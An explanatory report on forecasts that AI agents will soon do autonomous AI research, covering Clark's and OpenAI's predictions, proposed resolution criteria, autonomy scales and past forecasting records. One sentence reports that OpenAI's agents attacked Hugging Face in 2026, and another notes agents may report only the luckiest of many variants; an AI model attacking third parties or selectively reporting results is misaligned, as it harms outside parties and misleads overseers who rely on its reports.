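# Forecasts that AI agents will do meaningful autonomous research within a year, and how to judge them

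## What the forecasts say and why AI research is singled out

Forecasts of autonomous AI research predict that AI agents will soon do scientific research with little or no human help. An agent is an AI model that works in a loop on a task, using tools such as a code runner and choosing its own next steps. Its research is autonomous if the agent does the steps that decide the result and people supply only a stated, limited input, such as the question. Most of these forecasts concern research on AI itself. The idea behind them dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence (*RSI Is the New AGI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI). Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. By August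 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, were racing to automate AI research, as Booth reported in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026).

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who also writes a newsletter on AI research, made one of the more careful forecasts in May 2026. In *Import AI 455*, he predicted that AI research would not be fully automated in 2026. He thought a model that trains its own successor from end to end might appear "within a year or two", at least as a demonstration with a small model; the most capable models cost far more and take the work of many people. He put the chance of AI research with no human involved by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Clark reasoned mainly from public papers and products, but he has a stake in the subject because his company sells the technology.

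Clark also gave 30% for 2027. If that means "by the end of 2027" and no such system has appeared by then, Clark's numbers imply a 30 in 70 chance, or about 43%, that one will appear during 2028. Clark's forecasts leave up to a 40% chance of no such system by the end of 2028. Clark said that outcome would reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods, and people would have to invent something to get past it.

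Clark's essay words its main claim in two ways. Near the start, Clark describes research with no human involved, by a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor. Near the end, he describes a frontier model that can train a successor by itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) shortened the claim to a model "fully training its successor". These wordings describe different events. A company could own a system that could plausibly build its successor and still keep all its researchers at work. An agent could also train a successor by rerunning a known recipe with more data, without doing the research needed to find a better one. Clark's essay gives dates but lacks resolution criteria, the written rules forecasters use to settle what counts as the forecast coming true, by when, and who decides.

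### Discovery, routine research and replacement

In public debate, people often conflate three predictions: that an agent will make one notable discovery, that agents will routinely do research that matters, and that agents will replace human researchers.

A forecast of a discovery needs only one success to come true, however many attempts fail. In an example from Clark's essay, a team of mathematicians directed a system built on Google's Gemini model at about 700 of the problems associated with Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they tentatively thought was of mild wider interest. That one could count as a first discovery. Judging whether the system routinely does useful mathematics requires the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. Here it was just under 2% for a solution of any sort and 1 in 700 for an interesting one. Base rates in this field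 become outdated within months, and the discovery forecast has now come true in mathematics. In October 2026 Clark told an audience at the International Monetary Fund, in a speech printed in *Import AI 477* (2026), that AI had in many cases supplied the core insights behind solutions to longstanding mathematical problems.

Whether agents' research is routine depends on how many of the results that other people build on come from agents, at what cost, and with how much help. A forecast of routine research can be largely right while people remain in charge. A laboratory whose staff hand most of their coding and experiments to agents may move much faster, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, set out to measure this kind of speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The automation of AI research and development (R&D), which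 means handing the work of developing AI systems over to AI, comes in degrees.

The strongest of the three predictions is that AI will replace human researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Its forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo, expect this in 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The definition in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* compares an all-AI staff with an all-human one and leaves out a mix of the two. A company might pass the threshold and still do better by keeping some of its human researchers, so even this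 forecast could come true without anyone losing a job.

Agents that could replace researchers could also do routine research, and agents that did routine research would make discoveries, but an agent that makes discoveries may not be able to do routine research or replace a researcher. It can reach a discovery by making hundreds of attempts at problems that suit it, whereas to replace a researcher it must also cope with the parts of the job it does worst. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, made this point in a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Schulman said that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but the work then stalls where the model has worse judgement or cannot check itself well enough. A model can therefore write far more code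 than a person without making its user a hundred times more productive.

### How an agent does research

Suppose a company wants a small language model to get better at mathematics. An agent begins with that goal, a copy of the model, a budget of computing time and a way of scoring the result. It proposes an idea, such as a different mix of training examples. It writes the code that assembles the mix and trains the model on it, runs the experiment, and reads the score, the logs and any error messages. If the run crashes or the score falls, the agent looks for the cause, changes the code or drops the idea, and repeats the process. When the budget runs out, it writes up what it tried and what worked.

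PostTrainBench, one of the tests Clark relies on, has nearly this form. The agent takes a small open model, which anybody can download and modify, and tries to raise its score on a given benchmark. In April 2026 the best agents scored between 25% and 28%, while versions of the same models trained by human researchers scored 51%. In FrontierML, which Clark describes in *Import AI 481*, the agent has more to decide. It gets a task description, a few sample cases, twelve hours on an ordinary processor and a budget of $10, $50 or $200 for computing power and data. It picks the kind of model, finds the data, writes the training code, checks intermediate versions and hands in a working system, which the testers score on cases the agent has never seen. On one task, generating screenshots, the top-scoring agent adapted an existing image generator, while other high scorers had a language model write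 a program that drew the picture.

Even with that much freedom, the testers had chosen the problem and how to score it before any agent started. People can also step in later to pick among the agent's ideas, repair a stalled run, judge whether a surprising number is a finding or a bug, and decide which results are worth reading. A person who fixes a broken software installation leaves the research to the agent, but one who tells it which hypothesis to test may be taking the decisive step. In one experiment that Clark recounts, an Anthropic researcher gave a team of agents a research direction on supervising AI systems, and the agents then worked alone and beat a method that Anthropic's staff had designed. The experiment was small, and the gain did not carry over to a production model.

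That division of labour recurs in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Clark and Marina Favaro. The essay reports that in engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that in research, Anthropic's model Claude can match or outperform skilled people "at executing a well-specified experiment". "Well-specified" is a large qualification, since specifying an experiment well is a good part of a researcher's work.

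A single agent can also direct others. In coding products already on the market, one agent divides a project among sub-agents that work at the same time, then collects the results. Only the supply of computing power firmly limits how many sub-agents can run, and some forecasts depend heavily on this. In Patel's debate, Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, described the argument that once an agent is even 0.1% better than every human at AI research, its owner can run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies in parallel, and their numbers will outweigh every other bottleneck.

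Adding agents helps, with diminishing returns. Toby Ord, whose analysis Clark summarises in *Import AI 475*, compared groups of agents with one agent that works for longer. If the number of agents grows by a factor *n*, the effect grows by *n* to the power λ, where λ would be 1 if the agents never duplicated or obstructed one another's work. Ord found that ten times the agents gave three to five times the effect, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. The gain is mostly in speed. A group of four agents needed about twice as much text-processing in total as a single agent to reach the same performance, but because the four worked at once, they could in theory finish in half the time. If the same rule held as far as 100,000 agents, which nobody has shown, they would have the effect of between 240 and 3,100 agents whose work never overlapped. That is far fewer than in O'Neill's picture, but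 still a very large research staff. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, which would have made runaway self-improvement less likely.

### Why research on AI

A new drug has to be tested in cells, animals and patients, and an agent can't speed up those tests. Researchers at Google DeepMind, in a paper that Clark discusses in the same issue, expect physical resources and real-world testing to limit AI scientists more than a shortage of promising ideas. AI research avoids most of these limits because its experiments are programs. An agent can write one, run it and read the output without waiting for a laboratory. Computing power is still a limit, since a test on a large model can be very expensive.

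Clark also observes that many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person a few hours. To judge whether agents can handle tasks of that length, researchers use the time horizon, a measure that Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon was around 50 minutes for the leading models of March 2025, and Clark put it at about 12 hours in May 2026. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it describes how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can run unattended.

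AI research also contains many verifiable tasks, whose results a test or proof checker can check quickly and reliably. A standard example is writing a kernel, the low-level code that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication on a particular chip. A program can check whether the kernel gives the right numbers and measure how fast it runs. An agent can therefore try thousands of versions without a person judging them, and developers can use the same scores to train the next agent. Anthropic, for example, has long asked its models to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Clark concedes that kernels are unusually well suited to AI because they are so easy to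 check, so progress on them is a poor guide to work that nobody can score.

The third attraction of AI research is that its results can improve the system that produced them. A faster kernel makes the next training run cheaper, and the resulting model may write better kernels. A proof or a drug, however valuable, does not improve the system that found it. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Clark describing the limit of this process, at which "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it". Anthropic describes the progress towards this point in stages. Until 2023 its staff wrote code by hand; then they copied short snippets from chatbots; from 2025 agents edited whole files; and by mid-2026 agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. The company dates the last stage, in which agents build and train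 the models, only as "20XX", and adds that it is not inevitable.

Whether the loop closes depends largely on research judgement, the part of research that is hardest to score. Many researchers call it taste, and it means skill at choosing questions, reading ambiguous results and telling which ideas are worth pursuing. A researcher with good taste learns more from fewer experiments, which saves time and computing power, so the proposal for a benchmark called *TastyBench* treats taste as a multiplier on computing power. Clark argued in May that AI research needs less inspiration than outsiders suppose. In his account, people occasionally have an idea on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but mostly they take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. A fairly uncreative agent could do the same, though more slowly than one with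 ideas of its own.

Clark's stated reason for preferring 2028 to 2027 was that engineering would not be quite enough and some creativity would also be needed. By October, in *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) thought 2027 was the more likely year for full recursive self-improvement to become possible, but gave no new percentage. Clark cited AI's advances in mathematics and strong results on TasteVal, a new test of research taste. TasteVal's makers define taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their test gives the model a fixed problem and measures only experiment design and interpretation, so a high score is not evidence that a model can find a problem worth working on.

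## Turning the forecast into a question that can be settled

Two people could accept the forecast that "AI agents will produce meaningful autonomous research within a year", follow the same news, and still disagree a year later about whether it had come true. Some of its terms are easy to define. "Research" can mean research on AI, since agents have already made notable discoveries in mathematics. For a reader in December 2026, "within a year" can mean by 31 December 2027. "Meaningful" and "autonomous" are harder to define, and the forecast leaves out how many times agents must produce such research.

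### Four tests of "meaningful"

Peer review is the most familiar test and probably the easiest to game. Reviewers judge whether a paper meets a journal's or conference's standard, and they rarely repeat the experiments. Papers have also become easy to produce. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that went from an idea through code and analysis to a manuscript and a simulated review. King cautions that a language model that writes a research paper is not necessarily an AI scientist. If each such paper had a one in ten chance of acceptance, a team that submitted twenty would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Review also takes months, so a decision on a paper from autumn 2027 might not arrive until 2028.

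Adoption by other researchers is harder to fake, because they spend their own time and computing power on the method. But it is slow, and companies keep many of their methods secret, so the most important adoption may never become public. A company could still game this test by using its agent's method in a minor part of a product and announcing that it had done so.

A list of problems written in advance stops a team from deciding afterwards that whatever its agent found was important. The First Proof benchmark works this way, with ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet made public. Aletheia, the Gemini-based agent that attempted the 700 Erdős problems, solved six of the ten, according to *AI for Mathematics* (2026). But whoever writes the list can fill it with problems that suit agents, and a problem may be open only because nobody cared about it. Few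 problems in AI research have a solution that everyone would recognise, and a list written in January could also be out of date by summer.

Measured gain fits AI research best. Researchers train a model with the new method and without it, then compare the two. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used this kind of test in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which describes the experiment Clark recounts. Their agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The main weakness of small experiments is that a gain may not carry over to a production model, as in this case. An agent can also try hundreds of variants and report the one that happened to score best. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, cautions more generally in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current algorithms tend to improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. A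 full-size comparison avoids some of these problems but requires training a large model twice.

Adoption and measured gain work well as a combined test. A company that puts a method into its main model risks an expensive training run on it, so it has good reason to check that the gain is real. Requiring a measured gain also helps exclude methods adopted only for show.

### A scale of autonomy

The same level number means different things on different published scales of AI autonomy. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, level 4 is the highest, but a person still brings the idea, outlines a plan, steers the work, verifies the results and decides which of them merit publication. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on a model for mathematics and search, the AI at level 4 plans and carries out the work alone within objectives that people set,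 and at level 5 it also finds the objectives. The 0-to-4 scale in *AutoResearch AI* (2026) gives weight to who validates the result. It places The AI Scientist, which writes whole papers, only at level 2 because people keep the authority to accept or reject its findings.

A forecast can be settled without choosing between these scales if it specifies who must choose the problem, steer the work and select the output.

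| Level | Who chooses the problem | Who steers | Who selects the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | A person | A person, at every step | A person |
| 2. Supervised work | A person | The agent does long stretches alone; a person plans and steps in | A person |
| 3. Unsteered work | A person | The agent | A person, from many results |
| 4. Single prompt | A person, in the first prompt | The agent | The agent |
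| 5. Own question | The agent, within a broad field | The agent | The agent |

At levels 4 and 5, nobody gives the agent any input after the first prompt, apart from technical repairs. Human selection is easy to overlook, but someone who reads a thousand outputs and publishes the best one has supplied judgement that the agent may lack.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the agent Aletheia produced the mathematical content of a whole paper "without any human intervention". But a research team had chosen the problem, which was to calculate quantities called eigenweights for a family of mathematical objects, the classical groups. To choose between levels 3 and 4, a judge would also have to know how many other tasks the team had tried and who decided that this one deserved a paper.

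Autonomy can also vary within one project. *ZGCM-1* rates experimentation and deployment at its level 4, but the design of model architectures and learning algorithms at level 2. AI agents could therefore run nearly all of a project's experiments without help while people invented the methods, so a forecast about new methods has to address who invents them.

When computers produced mathematical conjectures in the past, people supervised them, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) notes that a sceptic can still credit all such discoveries to people using AI as a tool. A person always starts the system, so this objection never quite goes away, and the only remedy is to agree beforehand on the level of autonomy required. The highest level isn't always the best choice, because an agent that picks its own questions may have more trouble passing any test of "meaningful".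 The same paper considers a system that develops its own "AI mathematics", which people may already know or find uninteresting.

### How often, and by which date

If one autonomous discovery in any science were enough, the forecast would have come true long ago. King's team built a laboratory robot called Adam to study yeast genes and described it in papers in 2004 and 2009. King credits Adam with being the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously.

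The answer to a question about a single instance also depends heavily on how many attempts people make. If an agent succeeds once in 700 tries on average, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 700 attempts and more than 99% in 3,500, though the agent is no better at research. To ask whether agents succeed routinely, a forecaster has to count the failures too, and outsiders seldom see that count. The forecaster also has to name in advance a set of attempts and the share that must succeed, for instance a tenth of all the projects a company starts in a given quarter.

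A forecast should also set one deadline for the work and a later one for the evidence. An agent might find a method in November 2027, its developer might announce it in January 2028, and an outside group might confirm it that April. A forecast for the end of 2027 would then be right if judged by when the work was done, but wrong if judged by when it was announced or confirmed. Outside confirmation is the safest basis for a verdict, but its date is the worst one to use for the deadline because it depends on how busy the checkers are.

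### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI set itself a goal of this kind in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Pachocki said the company planned to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, and that these interns would use a significant amount of computing power (*Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*, 2025). By March 2028, OpenAI wanted a "fully automated AI researcher" that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called both dates plausible but added that OpenAI had missed goals "miserably" before. The Information, a technology news site, took the 2026 goal to mean AI that could do research at the level of a research intern. Neither Pachocki nor Altman specified what an intern had to be able to do.

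Pachocki later filled in some of this. In March 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that an intern would take on tasks that would take a person a few days, as quoted in Hvylya's *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern*. In an April podcast, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), he distinguished an intern from a full researcher by how long it could work mostly alone and how specific its task had to be. He thought an intern could carry out a particular idea for improving a model, but he did not expect a system in 2026 that people could simply tell to improve the model.

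On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Most of this definition was in Pachocki's earlier remarks, so OpenAI did not invent it in September to fit its results.

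The 2025 goal was that interns would speed up OpenAI's researchers, but the 2026 definition describes only what an agent is able to do. An agent can be able to do a task and still save nobody any time, if a person needs just as long to explain the task and check the work. On whether research had sped up, OpenAI wrote only that its findings fitted a common impression among its staff that agents were meaningfully accelerating it. The definition also lacks a success rate, so an agent that finishes one such task in ten arguably "can" carry them out. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

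Even the deadline was ambiguous. OpenAI's figures on task success ran to July, and those on usage ran to mid-August. If "by September" meant before September began, the work met the deadline but the announcement came six days late.

The technology site Gear Live made the bluntest criticism in *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026). It objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade, and that nobody outside the company could check the work. Gear Live still thought the figures were probably accurate. That seems fair, since OpenAI volunteered several unflattering ones, but accurate figures do not settle whether OpenAI met an undefined goal.

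An outside judge would have needed a definition with a pass mark before the work began. The judge could then have drawn tasks at random from the researchers' real work, asked people to estimate beforehand how long each would take, and counted failures and interventions along with successes. OpenAI used an AI classifier to grade its agents' tasks and left out those with uncertain outcomes, which may well be the tasks that call for the most judgement. The judge would also have wanted human interns for comparison. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information in July that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. That is one insider's opinion, but it could be tested by giving agents and interns the same tasks and having researchers grade the results without knowing which came from agents.

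OpenAI said it published because the public cannot debate or govern AI properly without knowing how it develops inside the companies. It also wanted to encourage other companies to disclose their progress and to help the field agree on how to measure it, and it argued that companies should have to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement in public. Altman had also appealed to the public interest in 2025, while warning that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* suggested that OpenAI might have kept some of its observations private if its agents had not attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. The attack may explain some of the detail OpenAI published, but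 OpenAI had set its September 2026 goal long before the attack and would have faced questions about the goal anyway.

Other critics disputed what the milestone meant. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* described the intern as a layer of agents that take on bounded tasks while people decide what needs doing. OpenAI likewise says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. That puts the intern at level 2, supervised work. It is also compatible with *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, which gave the early answer "No". Gear Live proposed watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before. Release dates have the advantage of being public, but in 2026 OpenAI also had extra computing power, which can bring releases forward, and safety pauses, which can delay them.

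The goal for March 2028 is even vaguer. Pachocki called the system "fully automated" in 2025. OpenAI's September post describes a researcher that works under human supervision, while *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes one that could set its own research questions. These descriptions range from level 2 to level 5. Altman said in 2025 that it was more useful to name this goal, and "define what that means", than to seek a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that satisfied everyone. The programmer Willison called recursive self-improvement OpenAI's "new AGI" in *Research acceleration* (2026), after reading the September post. Until OpenAI publishes criteria, anyone who forecasts the 2028 goal is partly forecasting what OpenAI will choose to call a researcher.

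### A loose and a strict question

The loose question is whether an agent will produce at least one useful new result in AI research during 2027. The strict one is whether, by 31 December 2027, a leading AI model will include a method that an agent found without human steering.

| | Loose question | Strict question |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen | An agent finds one new result in AI research, on a model of any size | An agent finds one new method for designing or training models, and a developer uses it in a leading model. Faster code for an existing method does not count, nor does tuning its settings |
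| Leading model | Not required | One of the five highest scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined ranking, in the month after its release |
| Autonomy | Level 3 or higher: people may choose the problem and pick the best result | Level 4 or higher: people may choose the problem, but the agent must do the rest and name this method as its best result |
| Proof of value | The result beats the best published human result on a measure that the team fixed beforehand | In tests with and without the method, on at least two sizes of model, it saves 5% or more of the training computation at equal performance |
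| Deadline for the event | The team does the work and publishes it between 1 January and 31 December 2027 | The agent finishes its work and the developer releases the model to customers by 31 December 2027 |
| Deadline for the evidence | 31 March 2028 | 30 June 2028 |
| Who decides | An outside group that reproduces the result; the team's published account is enough to establish autonomy | An outside evaluator, such as METR, that has read the full logs, including those of failed runs |
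| If the evidence is missing | The answer is no | The answer is no |

The experiment by Wen and colleagues would have come close to meeting the loose criteria if it had taken place in 2027. OpenAI's declaration about its intern would meet neither the loose nor the strict criteria, since it identifies no specific result. The 5% threshold is arbitrary, but any fixed number is better than arguing afterwards about whether a gain was large enough. The strict question is also biased towards "no", because a developer could meet every technical condition and keep the method secret. A forecaster therefore has to multiply the chance that the event happens by the chance that, if it does, the developer opens its logs in time. If those chances were 40% and 50%, the right forecast would be 20%.

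## How earlier predictions of automated research turned out

People have been predicting automated research for almost seventy years, but few of them wrote down what would prove them right or wrong. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They had some reason for confidence, since the Logic Theorist, a program they had helped to write, had already proved dozens of known theorems in logic. But no program had met their prediction by 1968. The first good candidate probably came in 1996, 28 years after the deadline, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1930s. Even then, a strict judge could say that the program hadn't discovered the theorem, because people had posed the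 problem.

In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who heads Sony AI, set a much later date. The goal of his Nobel Turing Challenge is to build an AI system that makes a Nobel-worthy discovery "fully or highly autonomously" by 2050, according to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* Kitano gave no odds of reaching that goal, but others have made forecasts. King, who helps to organise the challenge, thinks AI will almost certainly become good enough, and wonders whether that will take 10 years or 50. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research laboratory FutureHouse, expects a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest".

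Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI was more doubtful. His team tested 57 agents and found that they completed about 70% of individual research tasks but only 1% of whole projects, from idea to report. The gap could arise simply because projects have many steps. An agent with a 70% chance of getting each step right will get 13 in a row right about 1% of the time. Agents have improved a great deal since those 2025 results, but this arithmetic shows how someone who sees agents succeed at single tasks can expect whole projects too soon.

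### Predictions for 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Altman wrote that "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". That November, OpenAI said it expected AI in 2026 "to be capable of making very small discoveries", and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Both predictions for 2026 came true when agents settled famous open problems in mathematics that year. In that field, significant discoveries came about two years earlier than OpenAI had predicted.

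The predictions for 2026 were also easy to satisfy, because Altman and OpenAI did not say which field the discovery had to be in, how much people could help, or who would decide whether it was new. On a generous reading, Altman's prediction had already come true when he made it. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its agent AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 matrices using 48 multiplications, which beat a method from 1969. The State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* points out that people had chosen that problem, written the program that scored the answers and decided that the result mattered.

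The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes about ten predictions a year and grades them in the next edition. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the results. In 2023 it predicted that self-improving agents would "crush SOTA in a complex environment", meaning they would easily beat the best existing results in something like a video game or a branch of science. It graded that prediction a miss. In 2024 it predicted that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an AI scientist. It graded that one a hit because a workshop accepted a paper by The AI Scientist-v2, although workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference.

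Their 2025 prediction was much more ambitious: "Open-ended agents make a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end". Before grading it, they explained what would count. People could choose the broad field and provide access to equipment, but the agent had to supply the central idea, direct the experiments and analyse the results. That is close to level 5, at which the agent chooses its own question. They also wanted some outside support, such as an independent reproduction or expert approval. In October 2026 they graded the prediction as partly right. Three groups had reported discoveries by their systems, but "their significance was not broadly agreed". The grade seems reasonable, and it shows that the outcome can depend heavily on what counts as "meaningful".

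*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included more numbers that could be checked. In it, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors imagined a leading company automating its own research during 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they compared their figures for 2025 with what had happened. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted, and got an overall figure of about 0.65. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, but AI had sped up AI research less than predicted.

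The overall grade depended on several choices. It was averaged by category, but averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given a pace of 0.75. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. For time horizons, the pace was 1.04 against a typical run of the forecasting model and 0.66 against the published curve, which contained an error. A reader who had relied on that curve in 2025 would probably prefer the lower grade.

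Their timelines changed too, lengthening during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes. By November, METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to had persuaded Lifland and colleagues that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario. The same month, Naam (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam found that the scenario's figure for task length was more than 110 times too high when compared with the real tasks that agents finish 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. Both conclusions could be right, because Lifland and colleagues were judging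 the pace of research and Naam was judging the length of tasks.

### Forecasts for 2027

In May 2026 Clark predicted that an AI system would work with people to make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within twelve months, by May 2027. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year*, which drew on The Guardian, paraphrased the prediction, so its exact wording is uncertain.

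Even with the exact wording, the forecast would be hard to judge by its deadline, because Nobel committees usually honour work that is many years old. The prize for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, came unusually quickly and still took about four years. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the chemistry committee, told Scientific American that a prizeworthy discovery must be useful, have a large impact and open the way to further understanding. Nobody can be sure of the last two within months. There is also no Nobel prize in mathematics, so the proofs of 2026 don't count.

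Clark also says little about autonomy in his forecast. If an AI system only has to work with people, AlphaFold arguably met the condition years ago. The prediction is therefore much weaker than Kitano's goal, although the two sound alike in a headline about a Nobel prize.

The 2026 State of AI Report makes a prediction closer to AI research: "An autonomous AI team beats human-led model research on equal time and compute". The AI team must also set its own agenda. This would be a fair contest between agents and people if someone runs it, and the report will grade the prediction in 2027. Another of its predictions reads only "AGI 2027", so the grader will have to decide almost entirely what counts as correct.

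### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of forecasting on general questions. Participants forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Their median dates were 2035 and 2030. In July 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' median date, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, up from the 28 points that earned AI a silver a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

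In August 2025 METR published a pilot study with the same institute, on a question much closer to automated research. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as far as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress in "effective compute", which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms. If a developer uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

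The participants also said how new evidence would change their forecasts. If evaluations showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters would raise their forecast to 18%, while the experts would barely change theirs, to 20.5%. They would have learned little from better scores on day-long tasks, because many already expected AI to master those by 2027.

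This question is still open, but the two-year period has to begin by the start of 2027 to end before 2029. METR's finding about Anthropic makes the superforecasters' 8% look low. However, METR found progress at twice the historical rate, and the question requires an average of three times that rate for two whole years. The study was also very small, and only one of its eight experts had a doctorate in computer science.

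### Cotra's forecast of the time horizon

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made one of the best-specified predictions. Cotra forecast the longest reported time horizon, at a 50% success rate, as of 31 December. The record then was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and gave a 20% chance of a result below 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40.

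Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too conservative. METR had estimated the horizon of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had almost run out of tasks that were hard enough for the model. Cotra gave more weight to which tasks agents could complete. METR had 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, though only four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Either project would take a person weeks or months.

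Cotra concluded that it was "no longer very plausible" that agents would still fail at half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra now guessed that the task length at which agents succeed half the time would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours for public models, very close to Cotra's January median and about a quarter of the March guess. If that figure is taken at face value, Cotra's January forecast was right and the March revision was an overreaction to one noisy measurement.

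The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed the tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added some tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. Cotra had expected new tasks and chose not to adjust for them, but the old and new figures are hard to reconcile. METR now estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have grown to about 49 hours a year later. The new tasks may explain part of the mismatch, but nobody knows how the latest models would have scored on a larger set of the old kind of task.

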